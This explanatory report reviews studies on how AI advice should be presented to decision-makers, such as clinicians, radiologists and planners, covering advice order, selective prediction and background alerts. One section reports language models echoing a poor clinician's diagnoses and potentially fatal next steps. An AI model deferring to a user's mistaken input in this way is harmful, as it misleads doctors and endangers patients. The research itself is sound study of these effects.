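This is better than either of them could do alone, because some of their mistakes cancel out. Now suppose she handles a product she knows little about, and her own estimates are off by 400 cases. With the same weight, her typical error is

√((0.6 × 400)² + (0.4 × 200)²) ≈ 253 cases

and the company would have done better to use the forecast unchanged. With a weight of 0.4, she improves on the forecast only if her own typical error is less than about one and a half times the software's.

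She could avoid the loss by giving the forecast more weight when she knows less, but people seem to be bad at this. Choi and colleagues cite research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people gave an algorithm's prediction only slightly more weight when it was more informative. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment had the same difficulty.

The calculation also assumes that the planner's errors are unrelated to the software's. The best argument for asking her first is that it makes this more likely to be true. If she starts from the forecast, her estimate will contain some of the forecast's error, and combining the two will cancel less of that error. But if she has only the same sales history as the software, their errors will be related even if she answers first.

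For yes-or-no decisions, how often the advice is wrong matters most. In the meal experiment, the forcing designs improved accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seem to have reduced it by about 5 points when it was right. At those rates, they would improve overall accuracy only if more than about one suggestion in five was wrong. The 5-point estimate is too rough to apply that threshold elsewhere, but in general, as an algorithm improves, the same protection should lead people to reject more good advice for each error it prevents.

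Asking people to judge first is therefore most useful when the advice is often wrong and they know things the algorithm doesn't, as with the planner who has heard from the supermarket. It is likely to do harm when the algorithm is much more accurate and people have nothing to add, since they will then hold on to a worse answer because it is theirs. The soup company could ask the planner for an initial estimate for new products and for customers the planner deals with personally, and show the forecast first for soups that have sold steadily for years.

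## Which order works better for clinicians?

Most participants in experiments on the order of advice so far had no special training for the task. A radiologist with settled habits from reading thousands of X-rays may resist a wrong suggestion that would mislead a layperson, but she may also be quicker to dismiss a correct one.

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* sets out radiology's names for the possible orders. When AI is a "second reader", the radiologist reads the images alone and then checks them again with the AI's results. When it is a "concurrent reader", she sees its results while she reads. When it is a "first reader", she starts from the places it has marked. The nine doctors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used AI as a first reader, looking at the software's marks before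 the original brain scans. Many approved products are second readers, but hospitals sometimes have a choice. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of software that looks for small growths in lung scans, includes a program that can be either a second or a concurrent reader.

### Forty X-rays of dogs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the one-step and two-step workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI, an image model of an earlier generation than today's, gave its confidence in each finding as a percentage and put a red triangle beside any finding at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start. The other eight saw it only after entering provisional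 diagnoses, which they could then revise. The researchers judged accuracy against the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the same images earlier.

| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, over all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding as present when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Right, over all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Right when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
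| Right when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Found the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |
| Average time per image | 191 seconds | 189 seconds |

*Only for findings on which radiologists usually agree.

The overall figures for agreement and accuracy are hard to interpret because only 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who marked all 1,320 possible findings "absent" would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group.

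The red triangles show anchoring more clearly. The AI marked a finding with a triangle only if its confidence score was at least 60%, so a finding at 59% went unmarked despite scoring almost the same as one at 60%. Radiologists in the one-step workflow identified 20% of the findings that scored 55–59% and 48% of those that scored 60–65%. In the two-step workflow, the figures were 25% and 40%. Real differences between the findings could explain some of the increase, but both groups looked at the same images, and the increase was 28 percentage points in the one-step workflow and 15 in the two-step workflow. Seeing the triangle early probably explains most of that 13-point difference.

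The order made little difference for critical findings, which need immediate care. When the AI flagged one, radiologists marked it as present 67% of the time in the one-step workflow and 65% in the two-step workflow. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may look for life-threatening problems themselves whatever the screen shows, which would explain the difference. However, the researchers made this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs confirming.

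The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so anchoring on it should have helped the one-step group considerably. It helped only a little, because these radiologists followed the AI more closely when it was wrong as well. They did 2 points better when it was right and 4 points worse when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the one-step workflow comes out ahead as long as

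2 × (1 − p) > 4 × p

which means that the AI has to be wrong less than a third of the time. It was wrong for about 6% of all findings. With only 19 radiologists, though, the gaps of 2 and 4 points could easily be due to chance, and the calculation treats a missed finding and a false alarm as equally bad.

The radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes mental effort. These radiologists also gave the AI an average of only 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the one-step group, although they took no longer in practice. (The slowest participant took more than five times as long per image as the fastest, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in time.)

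A clinic would normally have the animal's medical history and several images, whereas the participants had one image and no history. They also knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

### Seventy physicians and a language model

In a more recent trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a far more capable AI, a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with them on diagnoses. Of these physicians, 27 entered each case into the system at the start and could use its answer while forming their own. The other 43 first wrote their answers using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, after which they could revise their answers. In both workflows, the system could produce a table that compared the physician's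 diagnoses with its own and criticised each one.

The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two doctors scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

Physicians scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI scored 87% by itself, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians it helped. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so part of their improvement to 82% may come from looking at the case again.

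The estimated difference between the two orders was 3.0 points in favour of the AI going first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), which was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, which is larger than the whole benefit of using the AI second. The result makes a very large difference unlikely, but a 5-point advantage for putting the AI first would fit the data well.

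On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians did 8.9% better when the AI's advice came first (interval 1.1 to 16). These parts were worth 4 of the 19 marks, so the difference is roughly a third of a mark per case. This was one of several secondary outcomes, and when researchers test several, one can be significant by chance. They also used a simple test that treats every case as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is, because a physician who does well on one case will probably do well on the next.

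Problems with the software and the instructions may also have held back the group that answered first. In 10% of that group's cases, the system failed to show the table comparing the two opinions. Six physicians in the group did not follow the procedure for every case; some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. The researchers rightly kept these six in the main analysis, but a hospital with better software and more practice might see a smaller gap.

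Even so, these physicians were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed cases alone and then reviewed an AI's suggestions, which led them to correct between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses. One likely reason is that a language model can give physicians arguments to consider, such as why a diagnosis doesn't fit the blood test, while the veterinary tool showed only a percentage and a triangle.

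Using written cases probably favours the AI, and may favour putting it first. For each case, somebody had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and put the relevant results on one page. In a clinic, the doctor has to do this herself, and an AI that goes first has only what is already in the record. If it suggests pneumonia at that point, the doctor may ask fewer questions about other illnesses. A trial with a fixed set of facts cannot detect this. Language models also learn from many cases written in this style, although the ones used here had never been published.

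### When the AI anchors on the doctor

In the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier, the physician's first answer seemed to influence the AI's analysis. The AI received the case and the physician's answers together, which exposed it to the same problem that the two-step workflow is supposed to prevent in people. The person running the sessions noticed that the two sets of answers were often similar.

To check this, the researchers took 29 cases from each group. When the AI was given the physician's answers first, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 cases (48%). When the AI went first, the researchers compared its list with diagnoses written by physicians in the other group, and all three appeared in only 1 case (3%). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample was small and came from only two of the six patients, but the difference of 14 cases to 1 is hard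 to attribute to chance.

The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still add two she had not considered. Its list can be useful as a source of ideas, but its agreement with her is much less useful for judging whether she is right.

Suppose that a doctor's diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. She asks an adviser who, without knowing her answer, would agree with her 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong. Her odds of being right start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If the adviser agrees, they become

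1.5 × (0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 6 to 1

which is a probability of about 86%. Now suppose that the adviser hears her diagnosis first and, half of the times he would have disagreed, goes along with it. He now agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, so her odds after he agrees are only

1.5 × (0.90 ÷ 0.60) = 2.25 to 1

or about 69%. If she believes that his opinion is independent, she will be far too confident. A hospital that calls such a system a "second opinion" encourages this mistake, because patients and doctors usually take a second opinion to mean that somebody else has looked at the case afresh.

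A later study by some of the same researchers, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), shows that the size of the problem depends on the model. It tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published medical cases. Each model first worked alone, then saw the same case with notes from a simulated clinician, either an expert whose list of diagnoses included the right one or a less able doctor whose list left it out.

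The expert's notes made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the right diagnosis in their own lists, partly because the models copied the answer from the notes. The poor notes made them 5.4 points less likely to include it, on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro was hardly affected. More reasoning did not help every family of models, so a hospital would have to test the particular model and setting it plans to use.

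On average, the models also repeated 32% of the poor clinician's next steps that medical reviewers had judged potentially fatal. When Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the share fell to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried, while keeping the benefit of an expert's notes.

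A simpler remedy, suggested earlier, is to withhold the physician's answers until the AI has finished its own analysis. That analysis can't benefit from the physician's notes, but the AI can still use them when it compares the two opinions.

### Finding a tumour and judging one

Older radiology research offers another reason why order might matter in one task but not in another. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists judged 500 breast lumps on ultrasound images. In the first session, they rated each lump without help, saw the software's rating, and then rated the lump again. At least four weeks later, they saw 450 of the lumps again, this time together with the software's rating.

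The researchers measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen harmless lump. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The three radiologists averaged 0.75 alone, 0.78 when they saw the software's rating after giving their own, and 0.82 when they saw it immediately. The software scored 0.86. Showing the rating immediately closed more than half of the gap between the radiologists and the software, compared with less than a third when it was shown later.

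The advantage of showing the rating immediately is probably smaller than the study found. All three radiologists did the sessions in the same order, so by the second session they had already seen the lumps and practised with the software. Also, some of the researchers worked for Koios Medical, which sells this kind of software.

Barinov and colleagues note that earlier studies found little difference between the two orders, and they give a plausible explanation. In those studies, the software mostly helped radiologists find suspicious spots. If a radiologist marks two spots and the software marks a third, she can look at the third without giving up the other two, so she ends up with roughly the same list whichever goes first. But when the question is whether a particular lump is cancer, the two opinions can contradict each other, and a radiologist who has already called the lump harmless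 has to change her mind to follow the software.

This would also help explain why physicians in the language model trial were fairly open to revision, because they could add one of the AI's suggestions to their next steps without rejecting everything they had written. It is a weaker explanation for the veterinary radiologists, who often could have accepted a flag by adding a finding but seldom did.

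### Ten seconds per slide

Clinics are usually busier than experiments. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested what happens when pathologists have to hurry. Its 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

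With the AI, participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. They also relied on the AI more when time was limited. Without a limit, they gave their own earlier judgment a weight of 0.57 in their final estimates and the AI's a weight of 0.41. With a limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

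One common type of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and the results are less favourable than the averages when estimates are judged against that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, participants moved to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. People sometimes judge the same image differently the second time, and nobody did the second round without the AI, so some of the 38 might have changed anyway.

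There were 19 such spoiled judgments with the countdown and 19 without it. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases this difference is only suggestive, though it fits the finding that hurried participants gave more weight to the AI.

The study did not compare orders, because everybody first judged alone and then, two weeks later, saw the AI's estimate immediately. It does suggest that the drawbacks of showing advice first may be greater on a busy ward than in an unhurried trial. Requiring a hurried doctor to enter her own judgment before she sees the AI's answer might protect her by making her look at the case first. But she might enter any plausible number to get to the answer sooner, and then the requirement would protect her very little.

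### Why the studies disagree

The trials with veterinary radiologists, general physicians and breast radiologists all favour showing the AI's answer first, though none gives strong evidence. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite. In this experiment, physicians diagnosed cases without AI, with its advice from the start, or with its advice after an initial diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least. The physicians who diagnosed first also studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

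These physicians had to think aloud while they worked. Like writing a justification, this may have made them engage with advice they would otherwise have skimmed. The veterinary radiologists had no such prompt, and they often spent little time on the AI's results after entering their own. Answering first may therefore work well only if something also makes the doctor reconsider her answer.

The better order may also depend on how difficult the case is. In *The Devil’s Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos in both workflows. Answering first helped with moderately difficult cases but could make the doctors less accurate on difficult ones. The researchers attribute this loss of accuracy to professional identity. A senior doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may take a contradiction from the AI as a challenge to her standing, and resist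 it when she most needs help. Seeing the AI's answer first provoked less resistance but risked careless agreement on simpler cases.

The accuracy of the AI probably explains much of the rest. In the three trials that lean towards showing the AI's answer first, the AI alone scored higher than clinicians did without it or, in the veterinary study, even with it. Any design that leads clinicians to agree more often with such an AI will tend to raise their scores, even if they copy it without thinking. In the laboratory experiments that favoured answering first, by contrast, researchers often planted wrong advice in a quarter or a third of the cases. This tests whether people notice errors, but it exaggerates how much they would gain from extra protection against an AI that is rarely wrong. The GPT-4 trial included no planted errors, so it shows little about how the same physicians would have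 responded to a dangerous mistake stated confidently.

If an AI clearly outperforms a hospital's doctors on the cases they see, the evidence slightly favours showing the AI's answer first. The argument for making doctors answer first is stronger if the AI has not been tested on the hospital's own patients, because nobody yet knows how often doctors will need to catch its mistakes.

None of these studies could reproduce the fear of blame. Kentucky's judges released more people once a recommendation protected them from blame, and doctors may also feel safer following an AI than contradicting it. The veterinary radiologists' requests for second opinions are consistent with this. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those in the one-step workflow wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the two-step workflow. The one-step group may have wanted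 to share responsibility for contradicting the AI, or may have doubted themselves more.

A two-step workflow also lets a hospital see afterwards whether a doctor gave up a correct first diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, or kept a wrong diagnosis and ignored the AI's warning. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though reversing tended to improve the results. A doctor who expects a lawyer to read both of her answers might therefore stick to her first one, or make it deliberately vague so that any later change looks small.

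## Should advice appear automatically, on request, or only in some cases?

In both one-step and two-step workflows, people see a recommendation for every case, but at different times. A designer can instead show recommendations for only some cases, or provide only the information behind them.

### Four policies

The soup company could always show the forecast. The planner would then see every useful forecast, but also every bad one, and she would have to evaluate several hundred forecasts whether or not she needed help.

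The software could show the forecast only on request. The screen displays the sales history and a button, and the forecast appears if the planner clicks. This spares her advice she doesn't want. But it relies on her knowing when she needs help, and a planner who is confident but wrong sees no reason to click.

The software could show a forecast only when it estimates that the forecast is reliable enough, which researchers call selective prediction or AI abstention. If the estimate falls below a cutoff, a message tells the planner that there is no forecast for this product, and she works out her own. The approach depends on how well the software can estimate its own reliability. Software that has no data on the supermarket's plans may still rate its forecast of 1,400 as very reliable.

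Finally, the tool could show evidence without a recommendation. The planner sees last year's sales, the effects of past promotions, and reasons why next month might be unusual, and draws her own conclusion. Researchers call such tools hypothesis-driven, because the person tests her own ideas against the evidence. She has no figure to copy, but she has to do more work.

### Saying "I don't know"

A planner who admits that she doesn't know how much of a product will sell can phone the customer or ask a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know something. In five online experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could decline to answer any of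 them. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would rarely be sensible.

In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI had to request its advice. In the fifth, it appeared automatically. The fourth and fifth experiments were otherwise the same, so they best compare the two policies. In both, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

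| How advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Having to ask for the advice made little difference, because most people asked. They requested it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake and 4.5 when money was at stake.

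The share of right answers fell, so the wrong advice must have replaced some answers that would otherwise have been right, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. By subtraction, wrong answers rose from 40% to 87% when advice was on request and no money was at stake. In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI advice raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale among participants with no money at stake.

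The payments made people ask for advice less often and decline to answer more often, but people were still far too willing to answer. Calculated from the averages in the second row, the loss over the six questions was about 3 cents for people without AI and about 36 cents for people who could request advice.

Participants could not know how poor the advice was. If it had usually been right, answering more often would have been reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people decline just as rarely when the AI is reliable. But the experiments show that a button does little to protect people from poor advice when nothing discourages them from clicking it. Clicking to see the suggestion seemed to help more in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, perhaps because people had a photograph to reason from.

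### When the software stays silent

Selective prediction should avoid this problem by withholding the advice most likely to mislead. Developers often test it in simulations, which assume that when advice is withheld, people decide just as they would if they had no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians.

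Each clinician assessed nine patients in hospital with severe breathing problems. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can all cause these, alone or together, and each needs different treatment. The clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a model rated how likely each disease was, and for three of them, the researchers had marked at least one rating as potentially harmful. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the ratings. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones.

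A tool in a real hospital would have to guess which of its ratings were wrong, usually from its own confidence. The researchers instead used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong rating, and added a few right ones to make the filter less than perfect. These are the results for the diseases with harmful ratings:

| | No AI | Harmful ratings shown | Harmful ratings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
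| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the ratings recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. It also brought unneeded treatment back to its original level. But clinicians missed significantly more needed treatments than they did without AI. When a patient had a disease, they failed to treat it about as often when the tool gave no rating as when it wrongly rated the disease unlikely. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating these patients may do more harm than overtreating them.

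One explanation is that clinicians took the missing rating as an all-clear. People are used to warning systems, where silence means that the system found nothing. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients have pneumonia. A warning system flags 20 of them and stays silent about the other 80 patients, 10 of whom have the disease, so the risk for an unflagged patient is 12.5%. A selective tool flags the same 20, correctly rates 50 healthy patients as unlikely to have pneumonia, and withholds its rating for the remaining 30. Ten of those 30 have it, so the risk for a patient without a rating is 33%, slightly higher than the 30% across all patients. A doctor who is used to the warning system will badly underestimate the risk for patients without a rating.

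Another explanation is that the diseases with visible ratings came to mind more easily. But clinicians had to estimate the likelihood of all three diseases for every patient, so they can't have forgotten one. They had also ticked a box confirming that when the model withheld a rating, its prediction for that disease could be positive or negative.

The all-clear explanation also has a weakness. If clinicians had taken silence to mean "no disease", they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI, but they gave about the same number. Fatigue may have contributed to the missed treatments, since everyone assessed the patients without AI first. In an exploratory comparison, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work and by only 2 points among those who had, so practice may help. But the experienced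 group also contained more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effect of experience from that of profession.

### What silence does to the next recommendation

Withholding some recommendations can also change how people respond to the ones they do see. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. The analysis included 455 people, who each made eight decisions. For each one, they chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice.

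One group read that the AI would advise on every decision, and it did. The other read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. On two of the middle four decisions, which the software picked at random, the second group saw only "No advice available". All the advice either group received was sound. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

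Among the roughly 30% of people who rated their own financial skills highest, participants switched 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The contrast between the two groups was statistically significant.

Withholding some advice seems to have kept the experts as receptive as they were at the start, but it did not clearly make them more receptive. When an expert's first choice was wrong and the AI always advised, acceptance fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later. With selective advice, it rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that judging repeated recommendations tires people who already have firm opinions. Experts who received selective advice reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this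 raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference in acceptance needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is that the extra advice irritated people. In situations where the selective AI gave no advice, the AI that always advised recommended a different option, even to people whose own choice was equally good. The researchers found no sign that experts who faced more disagreement from the AI became less receptive to its advice, but with only 115 experts in the experiment, they could easily have missed such an effect.

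Higher acceptance helped here because the advice was always sound, and the experts who received selective advice also seemed to get more answers right. With a less reliable AI, the same receptiveness would lead people to accept more errors. For the soup company, the results suggest not showing confident planners forecasts that add little, and being more careful about withholding them from newcomers. The company should not assume that confident planners are more skilled. How people responded to selective advice depended on how skilled they believed they were, and had no detectable connection with the accuracy of their first answers.

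### Evidence without an answer

A tool that offers only evidence and no recommendation can't be judged by how often people follow it. Measuring accuracy isn't enough either, because two people can be equally accurate and make quite different mistakes.

Suppose two inspectors each examine 100 dented soup cans that are spoiled and 100 that are good. One rejects 60 spoiled cans and 23 good ones. The other rejects 77 spoiled cans and 40 good ones. Each makes 137 right decisions out of 200. They have the same sensitivity, meaning they are equally good at telling spoiled cans from good ones. They differ in their threshold, the amount of evidence they want before rejecting a can. The second inspector has a lower threshold, so she catches more spoiled cans but also throws away more good ones.

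Signal detection theory, a method for separating these two qualities, calculates them as

sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)
threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

where Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Both inspectors have a sensitivity of about 0.99. Their thresholds are about +0.24 and −0.24, and a threshold of zero favours neither answer.

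*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used this method to compare recommendations with evidence alone. In the study, 290 people in Britain saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked without AI. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, the recommendation came by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but got no recommendation.

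Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw recommendations had a lower threshold for saying yes than people without AI. The threshold was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower, the largest difference, with a recommendation and an explanation. People who had only the evidence had a threshold similar to that of people without AI. Knowing more about this kind of puzzle improved people's sensitivity but did not prevent the shift in threshold.

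Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, and accuracy figures would not reveal it. It is less clear whether the shift does harm. They estimate that the threshold was 1.16 without AI, so people were very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved them towards neutral. A lower threshold means more false accusations in a criminal investigation, but it may be what a hospital wants in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan.

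People working from evidence alone also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw a plain recommendation. For a planner with 500 products, an extra 20 seconds each would add nearly three hours. The soup company could reasonably use evidence screens for a few large or unusual orders, but probably not for every soup.

### A check that runs in the background

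Vyonne Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Then a yellow box on her computer suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high, she told NPR for *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. An on-request tool would probably not have helped, because she saw no reason to ask for advice.

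Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, see patients without a doctor present. Penda first tried an on-request tool, in which the officers clicked a button to get comments from a language model. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct comments.

In January 2025 Penda replaced the tool with one that runs automatically. When a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to the language model GPT-4o. If the model finds no problem, a green tick appears. For a moderate concern, the clinician sees a yellow bell, which she can open or ignore. For a serious one, a red pop-up blocks the screen until she acknowledges it, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

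Penda took many attempts to get the details right. It considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Red pop-ups also appeared too often at first, so Penda relaxed the criteria to avoid alert fatigue.

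Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, evaluated the tool in almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o and funded the study. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

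During the main study period, the physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool reported feeling no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, which was not a significant difference. The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

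The reduction in errors is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the physicians judged care from the notes alone, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Second, managers encouraged clinicians to act on the pop-ups. In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which could be chance, and clinicians with the tool left serious concerns unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the group without the tool. As with the emails to cancer doctors in Pennsylvania, nobody can say how much of the effect came from the pop-ups and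 how much from the comparison with peers.

Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the software's last rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. A clinician who takes green as an all-clear will therefore miss many errors, and a manager who treats every unresolved red alert as a mistake will often be wrong.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The health organisation PATH sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation funded it, according to NPR, though several Penda employees were among the researchers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment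 for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Treatment rarely fails in primary care, and one of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Independent reviewers again rated diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. This time the typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the earlier study may be avoidable.

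The trial also examined how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. Experts judged the advice in 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered only 28% of these responses justified. Clinicians seem to have made many unjustified overrides, often by following only part of the advice, even though it was usually sound and hard to miss.

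## How should fewer bad overrides be weighed against less independent scrutiny?

A stricter screen would probably have prevented some of the bad overrides in Nairobi, along with some good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of each it prevents, how much harm the bad ones cause and the good ones avoid, and what the clinic loses if its staff examine fewer cases for themselves.

### A worked example

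The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the soup company's software recommends whether to stock each soup in each region. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects an error, and overriding a right one always creates an error. The software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Follow every recommendation | Override freely | Override with friction |
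|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected (of 100) | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Right recommendations spoiled (of 900) | 0 | 150 | 30 |
| Errors that remain | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Friction cuts errors to 100, half as many as with free overriding. But the company would also have had 100 errors if it had employed no planners and always followed the software.

The comparison changes if the software is wrong more often. Without friction, the planners correct 50% of the wrong recommendations and spoil 16.7% of the right ones. With friction, they correct 30% and spoil 3.3%. If those rates stay fixed and *q* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, friction loses 0.2*q* in corrections and saves 0.133(1 − *q*) in spoiled decisions. The two are equal when

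0.2q = 0.133(1 − q), so q = 0.4

With 400 wrong recommendations, both designs leave 300 errors, and with more than 400, free overriding leaves fewer. The rates would probably change, though, because planners would notice how often the software was wrong and override it more.

One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. When 10% of recommendations are wrong, friction prevents 120 spoiled decisions and loses 20 corrections, so it does more good than harm unless a missed correction is more than 120 ÷ 20 = 6 times as harmful as a spoiled decision. A hospital could easily exceed that ratio if an uncorrected error can kill a patient and a spoiled decision means an unnecessary blood test. Recommendations can also shift how much evidence people want before they say yes, so the mix of errors can change even when the total doesn't.

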